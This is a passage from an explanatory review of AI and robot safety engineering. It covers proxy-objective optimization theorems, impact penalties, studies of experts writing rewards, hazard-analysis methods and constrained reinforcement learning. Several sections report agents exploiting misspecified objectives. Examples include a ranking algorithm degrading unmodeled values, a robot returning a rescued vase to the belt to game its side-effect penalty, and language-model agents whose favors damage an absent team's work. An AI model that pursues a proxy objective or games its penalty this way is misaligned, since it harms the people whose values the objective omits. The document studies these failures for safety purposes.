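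*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this as a theorem. In its model, people value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but a shared limit, such as time or money, prevents all of them from increasing together. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot pursues that objective as far as it can.

Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The shared limit is that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The ranking algorithm's objective counts only revenue and quality. If revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, optimization could proceed as follows.

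| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Algorithm's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first people benefit, because revenue and quality were low. After the midpoint they lose, although the objective keeps rising.

The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being stop at zero, where reducing them further would free nothing for the other two. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. Under this assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimization eventually brings total value down to or below any given level, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens exactly when, for every level of value, the states that are both possible and at least that good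 form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that any change to the world that goes far enough must end in something impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition.

The blanket accident partly fits the mechanism. The heater was the nearest clear surface, so using it saved the robot a few steps but created a fire risk, and the robot's objective omitted fire safety. But the theorem describes a machine that optimizes without limit, and a trained robot that simply uses the nearest surface will not seek out heaters. The theorem also doesn't give the point at which the gains turn into losses. In the table, people are better off than at the start for most of the optimization.

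The theorem covers only objectives that ignore an attribute completely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, summarize a criticism by Neth (2026), who examines the same model in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Neth's criticism is that an objective can also depend on every attribute and merely simplify how they combine. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues prove results for several other kinds of error, including that of an agent that judges most states of the world correctly and a few wrongly. If people regard no state as perfect, a single misjudged state can be enough for catastrophe. For example, suppose a railroad junction has four switch settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but rates the fourth 1 will cause the crash once it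 optimizes hard enough.

This worst case shows that a disastrous error can survive a strict test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting the optimization itself, for example with an agent that picks from the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the top one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two other remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Each gain in its objective is then a real gain, but the robot has to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. If the robot may do any amount of damage between revisions, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Revision works better if the robot reduces other attributes only when doing so benefits its objective. People should then include the attributes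 for which a little more of the shared resource currently adds the most value. At the start of the table, these are revenue and quality. At the midpoint, a little more of the resource adds equal value for all four attributes, and people should stop the robot.

This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A fire that breaks out while the household is asleep does not meet that condition. Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but the designers then need both sets of assumptions to hold.

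### Complete relative to what?

Many safety engineers do not accept that completeness is impossible. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, finds it odd that people call it impossible, since analysts spend much of their time checking for it. Ladkin advises analysts to state an objective criterion, show that the analysis contains every hazard that meets it, and then ask what the criterion leaves out. The criterion can be a vocabulary, in which case the analysts list all the objects in the system, with their properties and relations, and go through every hazard they can express in those terms.

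Suppose the home robot's vocabulary has five objects (blanket, heater, pan, chair, child) and three relations (on, inside, leaning against). That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 statements about two different objects. An analyst who read all 60 would probably notice "blanket on heater". This is a good answer to the dunce, whose helicopter is not in the vocabulary.

With 500 household objects there are 748,500 such statements. At a minute each, they would take one person about six working years, which a company could afford. For hazards that need three objects together, there are about 124 million ways to choose the objects in order, which would take about a thousand working years at the same rate. Sinha and colleagues' claim that nobody can enumerate all semantic constraints is therefore too strong for simple combinations but plausible for complicated ones.

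An analyst can go through every statement and still miss a danger. Someone who knows no chemistry may not recognize the danger in "ammonia in bleach bucket". The vocabulary also lacks any product that reaches the shops next year, and there is no criterion for Ladkin's last step, asking what the criterion leaves out. Still, designers can see from a vocabulary where their coverage ends, which they can't see from an ordinary list of worries.

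### A few general rules

Broad rules can also prevent harms that nobody named. A limit on gripping force protects fingers, eggs and pets. Halving the robot's top speed cuts its kinetic energy at top speed to a quarter, which makes collisions at that speed less severe. Robots can measure force and speed, so these rules make good constraints, and designers should include them.

Limits on speed and force do little to prevent harms that require neither. The robot laid the blanket down slowly and gently, and it could pour ammonia into bleach the same way.

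The broader rule "avoid irreversible change" covers both fires and poisonings, but it also forbids frying an egg and taking out the trash, so it needs exceptions, and these bring back the qualification problem. The robot would also have to foresee the fire to know that putting the blanket on the heater was irreversible, since anyone can lift the blanket off until the timer switches the heater on at six.

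Some requirements call for an extra action. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) gives the example of a robot moving a cup of water across a table with electronic equipment on it. A sensible person might push the equipment aside first. No limit on force or speed would lead a robot to do that, and a rule against changing things would discourage it.

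### Measuring side effects

Side-effect measures replace the rule against irreversible change with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the general form:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward the designers wrote, and b is a baseline, usually the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state s is from b, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The reasoning is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be bad.

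One measure, *relative reachability*, counts the states the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. *Attainable utility preservation* measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to achieve a range of other goals. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an action that strongly affects many such goals probably also affects what people really want.

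Suppose the box-carrying robot earns 1 point if it goes straight through the vase and 0.95 if it walks around. Breaking the vase makes 40 percent of the otherwise reachable states unreachable, so d = 0.4. With λ = 1, the straight path is worth only 0.6, and the robot goes around even though nobody mentioned vases. This is an advance over a list, but with λ = 0.1 the straight path is worth 0.96 and the vase breaks. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ can be very small. Designers who start with a high λ and reduce it step by step may go directly from a robot that does nothing to one that is unsafe. *Calibrating Conservatism* adjusts the weight during operation and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations, but someone must first define a violation.

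The choice of baseline also causes problems. For a car on a highway, doing nothing means a crash. In another case that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a robot earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match that outcome. Comparing each action with doing nothing from the previous step removes this incentive. But it also removes the incentive to close a front door that the robot has opened, even if the wind may knock over a vase inside.

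The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of the waste it releases, so it may release a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of oxygen. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind the robot breaking the vase, unless the vase is sacred to those patients.

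A penalty can reduce useful work even when designers specify the harm it targets. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that grant each other favors, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on that damage cut the rate of harm in the risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also cut the share of favors granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

Delayed effects are the hardest case for these measures. When the robot lets go of the blanket, the room has barely changed. To assign a large penalty at that moment, the robot must simulate the room until morning and assume something about its own behavior in the meantime. A common assumption is that it does nothing more, but this would make even a jump look dangerous because the simulated robot never prepares to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer for feedback when the penalty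 is high. In the bedroom, it would ask only if its simulation ran past six o'clock.

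## Studies of people who write specifications and hazard lists

The theory explains why specifications have gaps, but not how many gaps a capable team will leave. Some researchers have studied this by giving people a small task with a known right answer and checking what they write. Others have compared the hazard lists that separate teams wrote for the same machine.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

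Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train a simulated agent. Seventeen were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. The agent moves on a grid of 16 or 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent should avoid hunger for as many of them as possible.

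The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A simple correct reward gives one point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise. Yet 16 of the 30 experts submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one arrangement of food and water, an agent that maximized it perfectly would go hungry more than necessary. With food and water in neighboring corners, 25 of the rewards were correct, but with food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 were.

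Eighty-three percent of the experts chose their numbers by ranking how good each situation is. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so how long the agent can stay in a situation also matters. Only 30 percent mentioned anything like this. Booth and colleagues call the ranking strategy myopic and consider it the main reason why rewards misrepresented the task.

One expert reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger, and that having both is worst. The expert's numbers follow this ranking:

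| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | +0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | +1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points walking to the food and about 10 points eating for ten steps, the average time it takes to become thirsty. It then loses 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. The whole trip earns roughly 3.7 points over 28 steps, or less if the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food, while drinking for 28 steps earns about 8.4. The expert used 0.3 to mark a tolerable situation, but the agent can collect it at every step.

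Experts did not always avoid the problem even when they noticed it. Another expert said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

Many experts also fitted their rewards to a particular learning algorithm or its settings, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*. To test for it, they used three standard algorithms to train new agents on every reward from the 22 experts who had tried several and submitted one that was correct at least in the easiest arrangement. Of these experts, 15 (68 percent) had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of the algorithms. One expert's discarded reward led to about 28 steps without hunger per training episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one. The test did not include the experts' own algorithms and settings,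 with which the final rewards may have done better.

In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. The two resulting rankings of the rewards from best to worst were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. One reward led to about 6 steps without hunger per episode at 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. A designer who raises the discount factor to make a robot more far-sighted may therefore also have to redesign the reward.

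The experts wrote rewards, not safety constraints, and did not have to think of any harms. But designers could easily make the same myopic mistake with an expected-cost constraint, which also adds up numbers over a run. They might give a scuffed table leg a small cost because the harm is small, forgetting that the robot can scuff one every evening. Booth and colleagues also see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many of the rewards were correct only in some arrangements of food and water.

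### Choosing, tuning and checking

Experts also struggle when they only have to choose between reward functions that are already written. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to compare pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task, and gave them a ranking of 12 sample runs from best to worst. They picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time, and 55 percent of them did no better than guessing. When they also saw a score for how well each reward function reproduced the ranking, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time.

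The score, called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, compares the reward's ranking of options with a person's, pair by pair. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total. In the paper's example, a car receives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving that ends in a crash one time in ten has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The four options (safe trip, risky driving, parking and crash) form six pairs, and the rankings differ on only one. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, even though the difference is about whether to accept a 10 percent chance of a crash.

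In a follow-up study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on rewards from unaided participants landed on the pad in 20 percent of attempts, compared with 63 percent when participants saw the coefficient. The unaided group had only five members, and the reported spread implies that one member's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants in both groups worked hard, adjusting the weights between 44 and 50 times on average.

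To calculate the coefficient, someone must first judge which sample runs are better. Designers can use the coefficient to detect that a reward misstates a preference they already have, but not to discover a danger that appears in none of the runs.

People also have trouble checking constraints, which bears more directly on safety. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on rules such as "stay at least two cells from the red player until step 20", expressed in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win in a game of capture the flag, allowed a losing plan, or were impossible to satisfy.

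Participants answered correctly 45 percent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to approve rule sets, which made them mostly right about valid ones and mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the formulas into English made no measurable difference. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop once they find one winning plan, when they should be looking for a losing one.

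### People without training

Most users of home robots will not be engineers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, recruited people without AI expertise and showed 15 of them videos of simple robot tasks, such as moving a suitcase or stacking blocks. For each video, the participants specified the behavior both as a goal, which was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, which was a table of points for taking an action while a fact is true.

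Participants got 82 percent of the goals and 53 percent of the rewards wrong. Their most common mistake with goals was to include a temporary fact. For example, they might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts it down at the end, which makes the goal impossible to achieve. The way the videos presented the facts explains much of the error rate. When the researchers changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, five participants got 27 percent of the goals and 33 percent of the rewards wrong.

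Another 15 people did the reverse task, reading a correct goal or reward and picking the matching video out of three. They were right more than 90 percent of the time with both forms. Recognizing what a specification leads to thus seems much easier than writing one, at least in tasks with six or seven relevant facts and no element of chance. The results probably differ from those of the capture-the-flag study because matching a video means comparing three courses of events, while approving a set of rules means considering every plan the rules allow.

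Users may also not know what to worry about. *Is it always watching?* (2025) reports interviews with 19 potential users of social robots for the home, all of whom had used chatbots and smart home devices. About half did not know the term "social robot", and most explained it by comparison with existing technology such as Alexa or ChatGPT. They sometimes found it hard to anticipate risks because the robots were so new. Someone who imagines a robot as a better smart speaker has little reason to think of hazards involving blankets and heaters, since a speaker cannot carry anything.

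### Two hazard lists for the same equipment

In the experiments on rewards and goals, the researchers told or showed participants what to specify, and the participants' difficulty was in expressing it. People who list hazards have to find out what to prevent, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check their work against.

In *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006), Caseley, Guerra and Froome compared two contractors competing to supply the same vehicle-mounted equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, employed experienced safety engineers and spent almost the same time on related tasks, 344 and 350 hours. Yet each missed hazards that look obvious in hindsight. Only one listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

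To estimate how many hazards were on neither list, Caseley and colleagues used *capture-recapture*, a method by which biologists count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 20 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A later catch of 30 fish includes 15 with tags. Since half of the second catch has tags, the 20 tagged fish are probably about half of all the fish, which makes 40. For hazards, one contractor's list takes the place of the tagged fish and the other's takes the place of the second catch:

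estimated total = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and N₁₂ is the number of hazards on both. Independent safety auditors matched the lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at its end.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
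| Share found by contractor 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Share found by contractor 2 | 49% | 88% |

At the midpoint, the estimated total is 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards, so 11 or 12 were missing from both lists. At the end, the estimated total is 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9, so about one was missing from both.

The lists clearly became more alike, but the estimated total is less reliable than a count of fish. At the midpoint, the two lists together contained 56 different hazards, more than the estimated total at the end. A different auditor did the second comparison without seeing the results of the first, and matching hazards takes judgment. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. The contractors' designs also differed, and a hazard that exists in only one design can't appear on both lists, so it raises the estimate.

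The contractors gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards that appeared on both final lists. In two cases, one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Differences in design explained most of the large disagreements. For instance, one contractor used more toxic materials.

### Hazards that both teams overlook

Capture-recapture works only if each team's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the other team found it. Hazards seldom meet this condition, because some are easier for every team to find than others.

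Suppose two teams list the hazards of a machine that has 100. Fifty are obvious, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding any one of them. The other 50 are obscure, and the chance is 10 percent. Each team will find about 45 obvious hazards and 5 obscure ones, or 50 in total. About 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 obvious hazards and 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 obscure ones will be on both lists, or about 41 in total. The estimated number of hazards is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, so each team appears to have found 82 percent of the hazards when it has found only half.

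If the machine had another 50 hazards that neither team could think of, the estimate would still be 61. The two defense contractors worked separately, but they followed the same standard and relied on similar techniques, checklists and experience. They probably tended to overlook the same things, so the true share of hazards they found may well be below 85 percent. Similarly, if two teams listed hazards for the home robot and neither thought of a heater on a timer, the risk of that fire would not affect the estimate.

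### Methods for finding hazards

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that safety engineers have more than a hundred techniques for hazard analysis but use only a few regularly. Four common ones differ in where the analysis begins.

- **Fault tree analysis** begins with an accident and works backward. For "the blanket burns", the tree would have two conditions that must both hold: the blanket lies on the heater, and the heater is on. The second would branch again, because either a timer or a person could switch the heater on.
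- **Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** begins with the components. For each one, such as the gripper or a wheel motor, the analysts ask how it could fail and what would follow. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect.
- **A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** begins with the intended operation. A team goes through it piece by piece and uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to think of deviations.
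- **Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** begins with the losses to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Analysts then examine every command.

These starting points affect which requirements an analyst is likely to miss. Analysts can use a fault tree to explain the blanket fire thoroughly, but only after somebody has thought of such a fire. They would probably miss it with FMEA, because no component of the robot failed.

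STPA is more promising here because it also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook, which lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it; give it when it causes a hazard; give it too early, too late or out of order; or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. For the command "release the blanket", STPA would rightly lead an analyst to ask when releasing it causes a hazard, but the analyst would still have to identify those situations, such as the presence of a heater, without help from the method.

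Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system (a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system). For each task, the group had two hours of training in the method, then up to two hours to write one shared list of safety requirements for the software. *Recall* is a list's share of all the requirements found for that system with the three methods. *Coverage* is the share of requirement types, such as those for missing inputs or wrong outputs, that appear on the list.

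| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 |

The differences in recall were statistically significant, as was the extra time STPA took. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA seems the most thorough of the three methods but the slowest for beginners.

The three average recall figures, however, add up to exactly 1. This can happen only if no two lists shared a requirement, or if the total counted shared requirements more than once. Either way, "recall" here measures how long a list was compared with the other two, not what share of the necessary requirements the students found. The comparison is also based on just nine lists, written by students with little experience in safety analysis.

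Other evidence on STPA is mixed. The *STPA Handbook* claims that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) compared analyses of the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and found that the two methods gave similar results.

Robot designers now use such methods for machines that touch people. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) studies a robot that helps people dress. The researchers derived requirements from separate analyses of human errors and robot behavior, and the second analysis used the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". One requirement is that the robot must tell a user who asks for a garment they are already wearing, which a designer who thought only about collisions and forces could easily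 miss. One researcher then translated the safety requirements into a structured language that software can process, and another checked the translation.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes a similar analysis for a robot that helps patients with physical impairments during breast screening. The analysts worked through a diagram of the whole procedure and added requirements such as repeating safety checks after an interruption. They present the result as input for later testing, not as evidence that the robot is safe. Neither project had a second team analyze the same robot independently, so there is no estimate of how much the analysts missed.

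### What researchers compare the lists with

Concern about omissions is old. Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, noted that critics were complaining about missed causes of accidents while empirical tests of the methods remained uncommon. Caseley and colleagues report three measures from Suokas's work, each of which compares a hazard list with something different:

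- *Reliability* is the share of all hazards found in an experiment that one person or team found. For HAZOP, it reached 100 percent in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50 percent when the count included the events and conditions that lead to accidents.
- *Coverage* is the share of the known hazards a method is designed to find that it did find. For HAZOP, it was 89 percent.
- *Validity* is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the analysis had also identified. For HAZOP, it was 71 percent.

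Experience did not guarantee a better list. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

Measures of reliability and coverage, like capture-recapture estimates, depend on which hazards other analysts thought of. A hazard that everyone in an experiment misses is left out of the total and lowers no one's score. Validity is a better test because it compares the analysts' hazards with accidents, which happen whether or not anyone thought of them. Suokas and Pyy tested validity this way in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, using 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank.

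Designers of a new kind of robot have few accident reports to use, and none yet from its later years of service. Reports are incomplete even for old machines because, as Caseley and colleagues point out, a system may reach the end of its service life before accidents have revealed all its hazards. The 71 percent for HAZOP is therefore a share of the hazards that had already led to a reported accident, and nobody has measured the share for other hazards.

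## Experiments in which robots learn to foresee violations

Lists of hazards have gaps, and control theory needs an accurate model that designers often lack. Several research groups have therefore let robots learn from experience which states lead to a violation. Günster and colleagues did this with a method called D-ATACOM and compared it with handwritten constraints.

### How D-ATACOM works

The method needs equations for how the robot's own body responds to its motors, and it receives the value of the constraint, k, at every step. It does not need a formula for k or a model of the surroundings. It has six parts:

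1. A neural network learns the feasibility value V, the expected total of future violations, from the robot's recorded steps.
2. The network also estimates how widely the actual total may vary. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the method treats the possible totals as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).
3. The method requires the average of the worst outcomes, the *conditional value at risk* or CVaR, to stay below a threshold δ.
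4. A separate memory keeps records of past failures. Otherwise, as the robot improved, records of uneventful steps would push the failures out of the main memory and the network would become too optimistic.
5. After each run, the algorithm adjusts δ. If the violations exceeded a budget that the designers chose, δ falls and the robot has to be more careful. If they stayed below it, δ rises and the robot can explore more.
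6. A mapping turns the policy's choice into a motor command that respects the learned limit.

For a bell curve, the limit in step 3 is

CVaR = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α) ≤ δ

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the outcomes below it, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the designers care about the worst tenth of outcomes, so α is 0.9. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, φ is 0.1755, and the CVaR is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.1755/0.1 = 0.2255. With a threshold of 0.1, this state would pass if judged by its mean but fail if judged by its CVaR.

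After tuning, Günster and colleagues used much larger tails in their experiments, averaging over the worst 90 percent of outcomes in two tasks and the worst 50 percent in the third. In the example, the CVaR over the worst 90 percent is 0.0695, hardly more than the mean. They found that a smaller tail made the robot safer when the threshold was fixed, but that the adaptive threshold can largely compensate for a large tail.

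The mapping in step 6 comes from an older method, ATACOM, and treats the limit as a surface in the space of states. The robot can move almost freely far from this surface, but close to it the mapping keeps mainly the part of the command that runs along the surface. If the home robot is driving with a wall on its left and its policy outputs "forward and left", the mapping keeps "forward" and removes most of "left". The mapping also corrects for motion the robot did not cause, such as another robot approaching.

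### Three simulated tasks

Günster and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the cart with its pole, the room with a second robot, and air hockey. They compared it with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores constraints, and with four safe algorithms (LagSAC, WCSAC, RCPO and PPOLag) that penalize violations and raise the penalty as long as violations exceed a set limit. They trained each method 25 times with different random seeds.

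On the cart, D-ATACOM learned faster than the other safe algorithms and kept violations small. SAC and RCPO earned more reward, but SAC disregarded the limit on the pole's angle and RCPO had about as many violations. D-ATACOM was sensitive to its budget, which the researchers set at 40, compared with 5 for the others. With a budget of 5 or less, the threshold shrank toward zero and the robot only balanced the pole where it started. A home robot that stayed in one place would be useless, though the researchers note that such caution may be preferable where safety matters most.

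In the room with the second robot, D-ATACOM was the safest and most successful method. Only its policies actively avoided the other robot. Günster and colleagues suggest that the penalty-based algorithms got stuck because avoiding a collision requires a detour, which conflicts with heading for the target. The comparison slightly favors D-ATACOM, though, because it had equations for the motion of the robot it controlled and the four safe algorithms it was compared with did not.

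In air hockey, an arm with three joints had to shoot a puck into a goal without touching the sides of the table or exceeding its joint limits. D-ATACOM broke these limits less than the other safe algorithms, but it learned more slowly and its final score was lower. The difference came mostly from pucks near the edge, which the arm could not hit properly without breaking a limit. D-ATACOM gave up these shots, while LagSAC and WCSAC took them unsafely. Without those starting positions, D-ATACOM's score rose more than the other two algorithms' scores, and their violations fell more than D-ATACOM's.

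The air hockey experiment also tested the older ATACOM with two handwritten constraints. The first took future motion into account, so that an arm within its limits could always stay there. D-ATACOM performed almost as well as ATACOM with this constraint. The second constraint lacked this property, and with it the arm scored and broke its limits about as much as under SAC, which had no constraint.

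The same problem arose in the hallway example, where a limit on distance alone did not stop the robot in time. Designers can identify the right failure and describe it correctly, yet still get hardly any protection. This result comes from a single simulated task, but SafeLayerTD3, which learns to predict the constraint itself instead of violations further ahead, also struggled to keep the arm safe in that task.

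### Why the robot has to fail first

With D-ATACOM, designers don't have to write the rule that keeps the pole recoverable, because the robot learned an approximation of it from experience. But the robot learned this from the positive k it received each time it broke a rule that people had written. It can learn from this signal to predict when it will break those rules, but not what else should count as a failure. If the air hockey arm had shot the puck at a spectator without breaking its limits, k would have stayed below zero and the network would have learned nothing from the injury.

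The robot also has to break the rule to learn. In the air hockey experiment, the arm explored less with a strict fixed threshold, so the network learned the constraint less well and the policy took longer to become safe. Günster and colleagues consider the need to enter unsafe states an obstacle to training on real robots. They expect that training on recorded data first would prevent many early violations.

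A simulated pole can fall thousands of times without hurting anyone. To learn about scalds in the same way, the home robot would have to spill hot oil on people. Sinha and colleagues point out that trials with real robots contain few of the rare events that may matter most, so even then the robot would learn slowly about the worst accidents.

### Breaking the rules in simulation

One answer is to let all the failures happen in a simulator. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm to walk over rough ground in lunar gravity and bring its gripper to a given position. They ran 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel for a total of about 983 million time steps. At 50 time steps a second, one robot would need more than seven months to complete them, but training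 took about 12 hours on a desktop computer.

Their method takes away future reward when the robot violates a constraint, instead of estimating future violations separately. A small violation of a *soft* constraint, such as a limit on walking speed, cancels a small part of the current reward and of all later reward, and a large one cancels up to 25 percent. Any violation of a *hard* constraint, such as a fall, cancels all of it. The simulated robot keeps moving but receives less reward or none, so training favors policies that avoid states that lead to violations.

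Cancelling a percentage of the reward when a robot breaks a constraint can backfire if the reward is negative. Designers often discourage waste with negative rewards, such as a penalty for using power. Suppose the robot earns one point for its task in some step and loses three for using power, for a total of −2. If breaking a soft constraint cancels 25 percent of that total, the violation raises the reward to −1.5. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues identified this kind of problem and avoided it by making every term of the reward zero or positive.

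The trained robot broke no hard constraint in 5,000 test episodes on easy terrain. It did not fall, touch the ground with anything but its feet, or hit the ground too hard. But each episode lasted only ten seconds, and 5,000 episodes without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.06 percent per episode. An hour contains 360 such episodes, so at that upper limit the robot would break a hard constraint in about one hour out of five.

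The researchers also trained policies without some of the soft constraints. The table shows the percentage of time the robot exceeded each limit.

| Limit | All constraints | Without the leg posture limit | Without any soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006 | 0.001 | 13.92 |
| Hip torque | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Leg joint speed | 0 | 0 | 4.89 |
| Walking speed | 11.58 | 12.78 | 22.66 |
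| Leg posture | 6.45 | 52.91 | 38.60 |
| Foot stumbling | 0 | 0 | 3.42 |
| Foot slipping | 2.52 | 2.75 | 4.27 |

Without the soft constraints, the robot did its task about as well but exceeded the knee torque limit 13.92 percent of the time instead of 0.006 percent, so measuring only task success would not have revealed the difference.

The middle column shows what a robot does when designers write all the rules except one. The robot kept to most of the other limits about as well as before, but exceeded the missing one more than half the time, even with six other soft constraints and three hard ones in place. The hip torque row shows that an omission can also be harmless, because the robot rarely reached that limit even without a constraint. But the designers could tell which omissions mattered only because they had already thought of each limit and could measure it.

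Even with all constraints in place, the robot walked too fast 11.58 percent of the time. The designers set a limit of 0.25 meters per second and placed some targets 2.5 meters away, so the robot could reach the farthest ones in ten seconds only by moving at the limit throughout. The task conflicted with the constraint, and because the constraint was soft, the robot could give priority to the task. The figures do not show by how much the robot exceeded a limit.

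Kim and colleagues' survey of robot manipulation lists limited evidence for safety within the policy itself as one of the field's persistent gaps. The lunar study adds to that evidence, but only in simulation. A simulator doesn't have to match reality exactly, though. When the researchers trained the robot on rigid ground and tested it on ground that gave way, the gripper still came within 3.22 centimeters of its target on average. Similarly, when Günster and colleagues added noise and friction that D-ATACOM's equations did not include, the arm scored lower but stayed about as safe, because it had learned its constraint from the altered simulator.

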